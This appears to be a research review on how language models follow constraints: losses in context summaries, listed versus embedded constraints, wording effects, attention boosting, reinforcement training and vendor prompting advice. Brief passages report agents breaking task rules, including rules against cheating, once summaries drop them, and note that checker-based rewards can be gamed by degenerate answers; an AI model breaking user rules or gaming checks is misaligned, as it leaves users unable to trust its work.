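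In larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of the constraints on average. Constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often, and so did those that the user had repeated. Wording also made some difference. When gpt-oss-120b summarized agent sessions with a prompt from Anthropic, it kept 9.1% of constraints written as plain requests, 18.5% when they began "For the rest of this session" and 22.0% when they began "This is an important constraint". Using both phrases raised the rate only to 24.1%.

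Summaries kept more constraints in real sessions with stronger models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. The difference from Wang and colleagues' results may come partly from the models and partly from the test material, since Wang and colleagues mostly inserted constraints into unrelated conversations.

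In these sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but it can't tell from them that it was asked to leave a folder untouched.

Losses also build up, because each new summary draws on the previous one. In another of Salle and colleagues' tests, the task had three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing from the first summary and nearly two from the tenth, even though the software's prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints.

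#### Does a list survive better than a sentence?

No study has directly tested whether a constraint's position in the prompt matters. The closest evidence is from *The Missing Boundary*, in which Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks with three versions of the history. Agents never broke the rules when they had the full original text or a summary that restated the rules, but they broke them in 87% of sessions when the summary left the rules out. Agents can therefore still follow a rule after it has been reworded, as long as the new text states it.

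Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the constraints outside the summary. A small model read each of the user's messages, copied any constraints into a separate record, and added that record to the end of every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

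This is a good argument for keeping a separate list of rules, but the list helped because it was protected from the summary. A numbered list inside an ordinary message has no such protection. The system prompt may be a safer place for rules. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the software carried the system prompt over unchanged after every summary, and the three rules against cheating were at risk only because they were in the user's first message.

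## Why might constraints woven into the instruction be harder to track?

Wording is the best-supported explanation so far. Turning a list into sentences often makes each constraint longer and moves its key number towards the end, and changes like these can lower compliance even when the constraint stays in the same place. But nobody has tested these changes on constraints embedded in the request, so it is unclear how much of MulDimIF's compliance gap between listed and embedded constraints they explain.

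There are five main candidates, and more than one could be true:

| Explanation | Why embedding would hurt | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The model must work out which words are requirements and which describe the task | Marking the requirements, for instance in bold, closes the gap without moving them |
| Dilution | Extra words surround the requirement | A short embedded sentence does as well as a list, and a padded list does worse |
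| Late value | The number or keyword comes late in a sentence | Moving it forward helps in lists and sentences alike |
| Competition | The task and the constraint interfere with each other | The gap grows as tasks get harder |
| Unclear rewriting | Whoever turned the list into prose blurred the requirement | People misread the embedded version too |

Ye and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble recognizing embedded constraints. They write that embedding keeps a request fluent but may make each constraint harder for a model to interpret. This claim is part of their definition of embedded placement, not one of their results, and their prompts can't be used to test it because the embedded ones also had extra sentences. To guard against unclear rewriting, they had student reviewers confirm that every constraint was unambiguous, but a sentence that is clear to a person can still be hard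 for a model to interpret.

### The same requirement in different words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, changed how a prompt phrased a constraint and kept the task, target, model and checker the same. Their test, WISE, has 100 short factual questions, each with a required length of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Nine models answered every question three times under each of four wordings, where N is the required number:

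| Wording | Place of the number | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 4th of 5 words | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 10th of 11 | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 12th of 12 | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 9th of 9 | 33.8% |

Scores fell by 6.7 points with the longer sentence and by 18.2 points with the sentence that ends with the number. Both drops are much larger than chance would likely produce. They are consistent with both the dilution and late-value explanations, but they don't distinguish between them, because the longer sentence also has its number near the end.

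Compliance falls by 11.5 points between the second and third wordings, even though they are almost equally long and the number moves by only two places. Neither length nor the number's later position explains a drop of that size. The third wording also separates the number from the word "words", which could matter more because "exactly 8 words" is a common phrase that will have appeared many times in a model's training data.

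The rest of the WISE results fit this idea. Zhan and colleagues tested 11 alternatives to the short direct sentence in three experiments, two with the same 11 models and one with nine of them. Sorting them by how much of the phrase "exactly N words" they keep gives three groups that don't overlap:

| What the wording keeps | Number of wordings | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly N words" | 3 | between +0.7 and −6.7 points |
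| "N words" without "exactly" | 4 | between −8.6 and −15.2 points |
| Neither, with the number apart from "words" | 4 | between −18.2 and −30.5 points |

Even the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the direct sentence. This grouping is new and was made after seeing the scores, so it needs a new test. If it holds, embedding a constraint should do little harm when the key phrase stays whole, as in "explain in exactly 50 words why the sky is blue".

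#### Models disagree about what is hard

The averages hide large differences. For six of the nine models, the table gives compliance with the short sentence and the change in percentage points with each of the other wordings:

| Model | Short | Longer | Number last | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | −16 | −45 | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | +4 | +1 | −15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | −15 | −28 | −44 |
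| GPT-5.5 | 58% | −3 | −2 | −16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | −10 | −27 | −34 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 49% | −15 | −33 | −23 |

Putting the number last lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 45 points but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5. Opus then did slightly better with the "avoid" wording than with the direct one, while Haiku nearly always failed with the "avoid" wording. Four models (Opus, Haiku, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek Chat) account for over 90% of the average drop with the longer sentence.

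Wording also changed which model scored highest. In a larger panel of 11 models, Opus came first with the short sentence, at 80.7%. With "Use no word count except N", it dropped to 24.0% and fifth place, and Sonnet came first. Of the pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places. A test of placement that uses one wording per constraint could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of placement. The two Gemini models that scored higher with embedding in MulDimIF, for example, may have done so because GPT-4o's phrasing suited them.

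#### Clear to people, harder for models

Five people read six of the wordings and judged whether each one required exactly N words. All five agreed every time about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", as they did about the direct sentence. Models still complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the direct sentence. Ye and colleagues' manual review therefore can't rule out that GPT-4o's rewriting made constraints harder for models to follow, even if the rewritten constraints were all clear to people.

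Some failures do look like misreadings. In another WISE test, the answer had to use a certain keyword exactly once. Six models complied 77.4% of the time with a direct instruction and 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. In nearly all the failures under the "avoid" wording, the answer left out the keyword, perhaps because the models applied "avoid" to the keyword itself. If so, they responded to the constraint but reversed its meaning, and putting it in bold would not fix that.

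#### When the effect shrinks or reverses

Compliance with exact word counts is unusually sensitive to wording, since an answer that is one word off fails. When Zhan and colleagues accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six models complied 89.4% of the time with a direct instruction and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording. The drop was about 9 points, compared with about 25 for the same models on exact counts. MulDimIF's length constraints include ranges such as 10 to 20 words, so wording probably matters less there than the headline WISE figures suggest.

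For JSON, the "avoid" wording did best. Six models produced valid JSON with the right fields and nothing else in 13.1% of answers with the direct wording, 16.1% with "do not" and 20.6% with "avoid". But almost all of this gain comes from GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% with the direct wording to 55.0% with "avoid". Without it, the averages are 14.3% and 13.7%. Both Claude models scored zero with all three wordings, possibly because they put the JSON inside a Markdown code block, which would fail a checker that reads the whole output. These results are a good reason not to assume that one wording is always worse, but they are weak evidence of how models in general handle format constraints.

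The WISE tests never change where the constraint appears. Each prompt states a single constraint in its own sentence, separate from the question. The study shows that some common side effects of embedding can lower compliance on their own. These drops are much larger than the gap of 2 points per constraint between listing and embedding in MulDimIF, but the study can't show that the side effects caused that gap.

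### Does extra text do harm by itself?

The longer WISE sentence has only six more words than the short one, whereas MulDimIF's embedded prompts sometimes explain the purpose of each requirement. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), the team behind AGENTIF, tested much more added text in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took mathematics problems that a model had already solved and reworded them to match the length they would have with five constraints added.

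The six models solved 94.6% of these longer problems on average. When the team added actual constraints instead, they solved 89.4%, even though their original answers had already met every one of those constraints. The longer problems alone produced about half of the total loss (5.4 of 10.6 points), though the team calls the effect of length negligible. The rewording may have caused as much of that half as the length did.

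This gives the dilution explanation some indirect support, because the scores measure whether the answer was correct, not whether it met the constraints. The added text was also part of the problem itself, so extra text around a word limit might do more harm or none.

### Does the task crowd out the constraint?

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Avni Mittal tested competition by adding a second task to 90 IFEval prompts, six for each of 15 types of constraint. The prompts already contained a task, such as writing an essay, so the baseline is one task and not a constraint by itself. The table shows how often three models met the constraint:

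| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five maths problems | 82.4% | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| Article to summarize | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Every added task lowered compliance, by between 1 and 21 points, but more work didn't consistently lower it further. o4-mini did worst with three maths problems, while DeepSeek did worst with five. Some of this variation is noise, as the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek with five problems runs from about 56% to 80%.

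The type of constraint mattered more. These are the changes in percentage points after adding one maths problem:

| Constraint | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Answer in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| All capital letters | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| No commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |
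| Limit on the number of words | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Each type had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough. Mittal compares the pattern to prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. A ban on commas applies to every word the model writes, but a required closing phrase matters only at the end, when the instruction may be hundreds of words back.

#### Forgotten, or applied to half the answer?

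A simpler explanation for many of these failures is that the model took the constraint to cover only the first task in the prompt. In one case, o4-mini was told to write a rap that ended with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then to summarise a news article. It ended the rap with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. In another, it listed three names for a dog in three bullet points, as required, but used four more bullets to work out the maths problem that followed. o4-mini had not forgotten either constraint, and its apparent reading is reasonable when the prompt continues "Additionally, please also complete the following".

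Mittal inspected 187 failures in which the model got the added task right. In about 90% of them, the model followed the constraint in one part of its response and broke it in another. This is closer to a recognition problem than to competition, because the model has to work out how much of the answer a constraint covers. MulDimIF's lists may have made that easier, since they had a heading that introduced the constraints as rules for the output, which embedded constraints lack.

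The revised prompt that restored compliance in Mittal's tests set the constraint apart and ended with a general reminder to follow the formatting instructions. But it also dropped the original IFEval task, which left the model with one fewer task. We therefore can't tell from this result whether separating a constraint from the request protects it against a competing task.

In another test, the prompts listed one to five constraints separately from the task. Adding three maths problems cut the share of answers that met every constraint from 86.8% to 69.1% for o4-mini, from 87.5% to 72.5% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 86.2% for Llama. So an extra task can lower compliance even when the constraints aren't woven into the request. Competition could explain the gap between listed and embedded constraints only if it hurt embedded ones more, and Mittal didn't compare the two.

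Constraints also interfere with tasks. Qi and colleagues (2026) tested models on mathematics, question answering and programming problems they had already solved, adding constraints that their earlier answers already met. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of its problems again, and Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 64.1%.

### Do models obey the constraints that influence them most?

If embedding makes a constraint harder to recognize or dilutes it, the constraint's words should have less influence on the answer. Token importance is one way to estimate that influence. For a token x in the prompt and a token y in the answer:

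importance(x, y) = p(y | prompt) − p(y | prompt without x)

Suppose a model has written 48 words about the sky and assigns a probability of 0.6 to ending there. If deleting "50" from the prompt lowers that probability to 0.2, then "50" has an importance of 0.4 for the decision to stop.

Zeng and colleagues estimated each token's importance from gradients, because deleting every token in turn would take too long. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The gradient measures how much the probability of an answer token would change if those numbers changed very slightly. A single calculation gives the gradients for all the prompt tokens. Zeng and colleagues then rescaled the results, added up the scores of the tokens in each constraint, and averaged the total over the answer.

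They did this for LLaMA3-8B with 200 prompts in each of three orders: hardest constraints first, easiest first and mixed. Total weight on the constraints and compliance were both highest with the hardest first. This order also gave the highest weight to every kind of constraint except those on content and on how the answer starts and ends, the same two kinds that the model obeyed less often in that order.

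Zeng and colleagues call this a strong correlation but don't give a coefficient. The correlation doesn't show that the extra weight caused the extra compliance.

Moving a constraint to the front might have raised its weight and, separately, made it easier to follow.

A constraint could also have a high weight because the model obeyed it, since the method measures influence on the answer that the model actually wrote. An instruction to write in German helps to predict almost every word of a German answer, but it helps very little if the model ignored it and wrote in English.

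The formula also adds up scores instead of averaging them, so a constraint with more words can score higher just by being longer. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare listed constraints with embedded ones, but this would be a particular problem in such a comparison because the embedded version is usually wordier.

#### More attention in wrong answers

Attention is a different measure from token importance, and it isn't always higher when a model succeeds. Qi and colleagues (2026) found that seven models paid more attention to the constraints when they got a maths problem wrong than when they got it right, especially towards the end of the answer. At each step, the researchers took the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention and counted how many belonged to a constraint, adjusting for the constraint's length.

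This doesn't contradict Zeng and colleagues, because "wrong" here means a wrong solution rather than a broken constraint. A model could follow a word limit closely and still get the algebra wrong. So more attention to constraints isn't always better.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes a similar measurement for models that reason before they answer. When reasoning improved compliance, attention to the constraint often rose during the answer. This is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that the increased attention caused the improvement.

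### Raising attention on purpose

To find out whether attention matters, researchers have to change it and leave the prompt alone. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, did this with a method called SpotLight. A user marks the important words, and the software checks what share of the model's attention they receive at each step. If the share is below a target, which was 10% in the main tests, the software multiplies the weight of the marked words by:

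target share / current share

If the marked words have 2% of the attention, their weight goes up fivefold, from 2 to 10. Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% then leaves the marked words with 10/(10 + 98), or about 9.3%. If they already have 10% or more, nothing changes.

SpotLight raised IFEval scores for all seven models tested. On average, prompt-level accuracy rose from 43% to 51% and constraint-level accuracy from 55% to 62%. An older method, PASTA, which adjusts only selected parts of the model, raised prompt-level accuracy by less than 1 point. Boosting attention can therefore improve compliance, but how much depends on the method.

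SpotLight's baseline scores are strangely low. Qi and colleagues' 2026 paper reports constraint-level scores 22 to 34 points higher for four of the same models. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scores 57% in the SpotLight paper and 90.7% in Qi's. Something in the SpotLight setup may have made the models perform worse, and part of the improvement could come from reversing that effect.

The prompts themselves may be one cause. IFEval's prompts mix tasks and constraints, so Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model separate them before marking the constraints. They therefore never tested SpotLight on embedded constraints, which they acknowledge as a limitation. SpotLight can't identify the constraints by itself, so someone has to do that before the software can boost them.

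#### Too much of a good thing

Another method, InstABoost, raises the weight of the instructions by the same factor throughout the model. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes instructions and the rest of the prompt as competing sets of rules. Boosting the instructions makes them harder to override, but too large a boost leaves too little weight on details the model needs for the task. SpotLight has the same weakness, and an extreme target made one model's output incoherent. This could be why Qi and colleagues saw more attention to constraints in wrong answers.

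InstABoost matched or beat the alternatives on 15 tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B. Most of the tasks involved emotion, persona, safety or factual questions, so they provide little evidence about word limits and formats.

#### Noticing a constraint without using it

Even a model that recognizes a constraint may fail to act on it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports copying a model's internal activity from a prompt with an explicit constraint into its processing of a less explicit one. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the odds favoring the right choice over a tempting shortcut from about 4 to 1 to more than 2,000 to 1.

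In GPT-OSS-20B, copying part of the internal activity changed almost nothing. A simple classifier could detect the constraint in the model's internal activity with 88% accuracy, so the information was present, but the part that the researchers copied didn't control the decision. Making an embedded constraint easier to spot might therefore help some models and not others.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

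Zhan and colleagues recommend a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of settings for several features of a prompt. A study of embedding could vary placement, padding, the position of the value and the difficulty of the task. With two settings for each, every task would need 16 prompts.

It is possible to move the value without changing any words or splitting up the key phrase:

| Placement | Number early | Number late |
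|---|---|---|
| List | Explain why the sky is blue. Rule: Use at most 50 words in the whole answer. | Explain why the sky is blue. Rule: In the whole answer, use at most 50 words. |
| Embedded | In at most 50 words, explain why the sky is blue. | Explain why the sky is blue in at most 50 words. |

The padded versions would add the same harmless sentence to both placements, and the harder versions would replace the question about the sky with a harder one. If lists and short embedded sentences did equally well but padding lowered both, dilution would be the likely cause of MulDimIF's gap. If the gap appeared only with harder questions, competition would be the more likely cause.

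Testing whether models fail to notice embedded constraints requires one more version of the prompt, with the embedded constraint in bold. Putting the listed constraint in bold as well would show whether emphasis helps in general or only where the constraint is hard to find. To check whether the rewriting made any constraints unclear, people who haven't seen the original list could write down every requirement they find in each prompt. Each version should also be tested in several wordings, since a single phrase can change a model's score by 45 points.

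The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose models meet about 84% of the constraints, and the list and embedded versions of a prompt give different results 10% of the time. A 2-point gap would then exceed the noise with about 1,000 matched pairs, or with about 2,600 constraints for each placement if the two sets of prompts were unrelated, as in MulDimIF.

Researchers could then apply a method like SpotLight to the same prompts, marking the constraint by hand and leaving the text unchanged. If boosting the marked words helped the model follow embedded constraints more than listed ones, and boosting the same number of other words did not, that would be good evidence that embedding weakens a constraint's influence on the answer.

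## Can reasoning, training or rewriting the prompt close the gap?

Training has come closest to closing the gap. When Ye and colleagues trained small models on prompts like those in their test, the average lead of examples over embedding shrank from 12 points to 4, and lists no longer scored higher than embedding. Reasoning raised scores with all three placements but clearly narrowed the gap in only one model. Turning embedded constraints into a list before the model answers would be the easiest remedy, but nobody seems to have tested it by itself.

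### Reasoning helps every placement

The Qwen3 models allow a matched comparison, because Ye and colleagues ran each one on the same prompts with reasoning mode off and on:

| Model | Examples | List | Embedded | Lead of examples over embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63.00 → 67.75 | 55.00 → 61.25 | 51.00 → 54.00 | 12.00 → 13.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.00 → 71.50 | 63.00 → 64.00 | 52.00 → 57.75 | 12.00 → 13.75 |
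| Qwen3 32B | 70.00 → 70.50 | 59.00 → 69.50 | 49.00 → 59.50 | 21.00 → 11.00 |

All nine scores went up. The gap between examples and embedding narrowed only for the 32B model, and grew slightly for the other two.

The 32B model was unusual. Without reasoning, it had the widest gap of all 18 models in the study and a lower embedded score than the 8B model. It also met only 78% of language constraints, such as capitalizing every word, while the 14B model met 90%. With reasoning, it also met 90%. So reasoning may have fixed a weakness particular to this model, and it might not help other models with embedded constraints.

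Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps where a model was weak, such as on embedded constraints, length limits and Level IV prompts, and adds little where it was already strong, such as on example prompts, content constraints and Level I prompts. The results by difficulty level support this, since accuracy averaged over the three models stayed flat at Level I and rose by 7 to 8 points at each of the other levels.

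The other figures fit less well. Language was the second-strongest constraint type without reasoning, yet it gained the most (6.4 points), while format, the second-weakest, gained only 1.3. The 8B and 14B models both gained more on example prompts, their strongest placement, than on embedded ones.

Reasoning helped embedded prompts about as much as lists, with average gains of 6.4 and 5.9 points. If it helped by letting the model write out its own checklist before answering, embedded prompts should have gained clearly more, because lists are already checklists.

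Training a model on another model's reasoning had mixed effects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA 70B scored about 9 points higher than the ordinary LLaMA 3.1 70B with embedding and 10 points higher with lists, but 8.5 points lower with examples. Examples beat embedding by almost 20 points in the ordinary model and by 2 in the distilled one, but nearly half of that narrowing came from the distilled model's lower score with examples. In the 8B pair, the distilled model did worse than the ordinary one with both lists and embedding.

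### Training on thousands of constraints

Ye and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The model wrote 32 answers to each of 7,906 training prompts. Each answer's reward was the number of constraints it met, so one that met three out of four earned 3. The algorithm, called GRPO, adjusted the model's parameters to favor answers that scored above the average for their prompt.

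The team did six training runs on four models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 8B and 14B each had one run with reasoning and one without. These are the scores before and after training:

| Model | Examples | List | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 40.25 → 89.00 | 36.00 → 91.00 | 32.25 → 84.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA 8B | 42.00 → 83.75 | 28.00 → 85.50 | 28.00 → 77.00 |
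| Qwen3 8B | 63.00 → 90.50 | 55.00 → 82.75 | 51.00 → 87.50 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.00 → 89.50 | 63.00 → 82.75 | 52.00 → 87.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 67.75 → 87.50 | 61.25 → 80.00 | 54.00 → 83.50 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 71.50 → 88.50 | 64.00 → 82.00 | 57.75 → 86.75 |
| Average | 58.1 → 88.1 | 51.2 → 84.0 | 45.8 → 84.3 |

Training improved LLaMA 3.1 8B so much that it did better with embedded constraints than any of the 18 untrained models did with any placement.

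Training narrowed the gap in percentage points but not in relative terms. The lead of examples over embedding fell by about two thirds, though part of that drop is inevitable when all the scores approach 100%. Models failed embedded prompts 1.29 times as often as example prompts before training and 1.32 times as often afterwards. Training removed most of the failures with both placements, in roughly equal proportion.

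The order of lists and embedding did change. In all four Qwen3 runs, lists fell from second place to last, while in both LLaMA-based runs they rose to first. Embedding led lists by 3.5 to 4.75 points in the Qwen3 runs, and each of those leads could be due to chance, but the leads of lists in the LLaMA-based runs are too large for that. All the runs used the same test prompts, so unusually hard lists alone can't explain why the two model families ended up with opposite orders. The advantage of lists therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed property of language models.

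The training set may have helped embedding catch up, because it contained nearly three times as many embedded prompts as example prompts. Embedded scores rose the most, but they also had the most room to rise. The study didn't train separate copies of a model on one placement each, which would show whether training on listed constraints also helps a model obey embedded ones.

#### How much of this carries over?

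The training and test prompts came from the same pipeline, with the same 13 subcategories of constraint and the same sentence introducing every list, so a model could do well by learning patterns specific to this test. LLaMA 3.1 8B made about 80% of its total gain in the first seventh of the training, and its compliance with language constraints rose from 44% to 99%. That looks more like learning a few specific rules than gradually getting better at reading instructions.

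IFEval is a fairer test, since its prompts come from elsewhere. It is also relevant to placement, because Ye and colleagues classify all of its prompts as embedded. These are the prompt-level scores under strict checking:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Gain on IFEval | Gain on MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 70.8 | 79.1 | 8.3 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA 8B | 61.6 | 79.3 | 17.8 | 49.4 |
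| Qwen3 8B | 82.4 | 86.7 | 4.3 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.1 | 87.1 | 0.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 84.1 | 87.4 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 86.9 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 21.3 |

The models were already better at IFEval than at MulDimIF, so they had less to gain. But training also eliminated a smaller share of their failures on IFEval, 27% compared with 70% on MulDimIF. Qwen3 14B, the strongest of the models, barely improved on IFEval. Some of the ability transfers, mostly in weaker models. Scores also rose on Multi-IF, a benchmark of conversations in eight languages, by an average of 5.7 points on the first turn and 4.2 on the third, although all the training prompts were single requests.

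The reward did not depend on whether an answer was true or useful, which is risky because an answer like "No. 0 1 2 3 4" can easily satisfy a checker. Ye and colleagues tested the trained models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and found that performance held up, rising by about a point on average. The exception was Qwen3 8B without reasoning, which fell from 89.1% to 79.0% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, a drop too large to be chance. These benchmarks also don't measure whether the answers to the constrained questions got worse.

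#### Did training improve attention?

Ye and colleagues compared each model's parameters before and after training. The parameters that control attention had changed the most relative to their original values, and the changes were spread fairly evenly across the models' layers. The team also estimated how much each token influenced the answer for a few prompts. After training, terms such as "5 words" and "capitalized" had more influence, and irrelevant words had less. They conclude that the gains come largely from the changes to attention.

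This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The parameters that change most may not matter most, since a small change elsewhere could affect the output more. A direct test would copy only the trained attention parameters into the original model and measure how much of the improvement carried over. Another would train a model with those parameters frozen.

As with Zeng and colleagues' measurements, the higher importance scores may result from better compliance rather than cause it. The published cases are hand-picked, one for each of four models. Higher scores could explain the gap between placements only if constraint words gained more influence in embedded prompts than in lists, which the team doesn't report.

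### Rewriting the prompt

Most developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can use a model to extract the constraints from a paragraph and list them separately. Researchers already do this for other purposes. *VerIF* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, uses a model to identify the checks that apply to each instruction. *ScopeIF* (2026) extracts a checklist of constraints, then uses a model to check that the list is complete and keeps the original meaning.

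That second check is there because extraction sometimes produces faulty checklists. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, people check such checklists for five kinds of error: vague items, omissions, invented constraints, constraints from earlier in a conversation that no longer apply, and wrong paraphrases, such as "unordered list" where the user asked for an ordered one.

Even a few extraction errors would matter, because the possible benefit is so small. In MulDimIF, models met roughly 85% of constraints when they were listed and 83% when they were embedded. If a model never meets a constraint that is missing from the list, the list has to include at least 97.6% of the constraints (83/85) to break even. It is safer to keep the original paragraph and add the list below it, because any constraint missing from the list would still be in the prompt. The rest would appear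 twice, and repetition helped in some tests.

#### Bridging constraints

The most developed method of this kind also keeps the original request. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, look for constraints that get in each other's way and add a sentence on how to satisfy both. For a text that must be "comprehensive" but under 200 words, the extra sentence might suggest short sections with bullet points for the key details. The method has four steps:

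1. GPT-4o splits the request into separate constraints, including implied ones.
2. The model writes 11 trial answers, and an evaluator scores how well each one meets each constraint.
3. For every pair of constraints, the software calculates how much meeting one lowers the chance of meeting the other. It then picks the set of links that connects the task to all the constraints at the lowest total cost.
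4. Where a link shows a conflict or no relationship at all, a language model writes a "bridge" constraint, and the software adds it to the original request.

The cost of going from constraint i to constraint j is:

cost(i, j) = [P(j) − P(j given i)] / P(j)

Suppose 8 of the 11 trial answers contain a required keyword, but only 2 of the 5 answers within the word limit contain it. The relative drop is (0.73 − 0.40)/0.73, or 0.45. Anything above 0.3 counts as a conflict, so the bridge would offer a compromise. If one more of those five answers had contained the keyword, the drop would have been 0.27, and the software would have treated the constraints as unrelated. Eleven answers are too few to make this distinction reliably.

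Zhao and colleagues tested six models on three benchmarks, including ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 requests with multiple constraints. The share of constraints met rose by 10 to 12 points everywhere. For GPT-4o, the paper also gives results for partial versions and for DeCRIM, an older method that drafts an answer, checks each constraint and revises:

| Method | IFEval | ComplexBench | FollowBench |
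|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 78.9% | 66.7% | 73.2% |
| Explicit constraints only | 80.5% | 69.0% | 75.1% |
| Full method without bridges | 84.5% | 73.2% | 78.9% |
| DeCRIM | 86.2% | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| Full method | 88.7% | 78.6% | 83.8% |

The version with only explicit constraints is probably the closest to a plain list, although the paper barely describes it. It gained about 2 points, which happens to match the difference per constraint between lists and embedding in MulDimIF. The other 9 points came from the conflict analysis and the bridges. The full method also helped most where constraints conflicted, raising compliance from 63.5% to 85.6%. So it seems mainly to address conflicts between constraints rather than their placement, and a numbered list of the same constraints would still contain those conflicts.

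There is reason to be cautious about these numbers because, as with SpotLight, the starting scores look too low. The full method raises Llama 3.1 70B from 75.1% to 86.3% on IFEval, still below the 90.7% that Qi and colleagues measured without any intervention.

The scores are also inconsistent with the paper's definitions. The paper gives each answer a second score, equal to the score of its worst constraint. On IFEval, where every constraint either passes or fails, the average of those second scores can't be higher than the share of constraints met, but it is higher in all 24 rows of the results.

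The paper reports about 25% extra computation, which apparently leaves out the 11 trial answers. A developer willing to generate 11 extra answers could instead check them with code and keep the best one.

### What the AI companies recommend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish prompt-writing guides that draw on unpublished internal testing and cover much newer models than MulDimIF does. But the guides rarely give figures, and none of those figures compare listing constraints with embedding them in a paragraph.

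#### Examples

The companies broadly agree that examples are useful. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and recommends varying them so the model doesn't learn unintended patterns. Google's *Prompt design strategies* suggests starting an outline and letting the model continue it in the same format. The sample prompts in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* state the rules and then add examples, the combination that worked best in Piao and colleagues' tests.

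OpenAI has become more selective about examples for newer models. *Using GPT-5.6* recommends keeping them only if they express a product requirement or fix a problem the developer has measured. That is sensible, given that examples made some models worse.

#### Lists

Anthropic has softened its advice on lists. A 2025 version of its *Be clear and direct* guide recommended numbered or bulleted steps so that Claude would carry out a task exactly as intended. The current guide recommends them when the order or completeness of the steps matters.

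The companies don't consistently use lists themselves. Anthropic offers a block of 13 unnumbered sentences as rules for agents that handle payments, where a mistake could be expensive. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* puts its coding rules in a lettered list but its rules for completing tasks in ordinary paragraphs. This fits Eliav's finding that lists have no general advantage.

Listing constraints can work against some of them. Anthropic says that a prompt's style may influence the answer's style, and that removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the output. A developer who wants answers in plain paragraphs therefore has a reason to write the rules that way too.

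The guides increasingly recommend fewer rules. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that one short instruction to be brief works as well as naming each kind of wordiness to avoid. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to set one or two hard rules instead of scripting every step. This is the best-supported advice, since the number of constraints affects compliance far more than their layout does.

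#### Order and repetition

The guides disagree on where to put instructions. Anthropic recommends putting long documents first and the instructions after them. OpenAI's general guide usually puts instructions first and background material near the end. Google's guide to Gemini 3 warns that the model may drop formatting constraints that come early in a complex request, and recommends putting the critical ones last.

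OpenAI's order is also meant to reduce processing costs, because the company's servers can reuse earlier work when text that stays the same between requests comes first. So the position of that text in OpenAI's sample prompts isn't necessarily where a model would follow it best.

The software can also change where the rules appear in the prompt. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's main interface for developers places the text of its "instructions" field after the user's input. A developer who switches to this model without editing anything may therefore end up with the rules at the end of the prompt, and would need to repeat any earlier test of where to put them.

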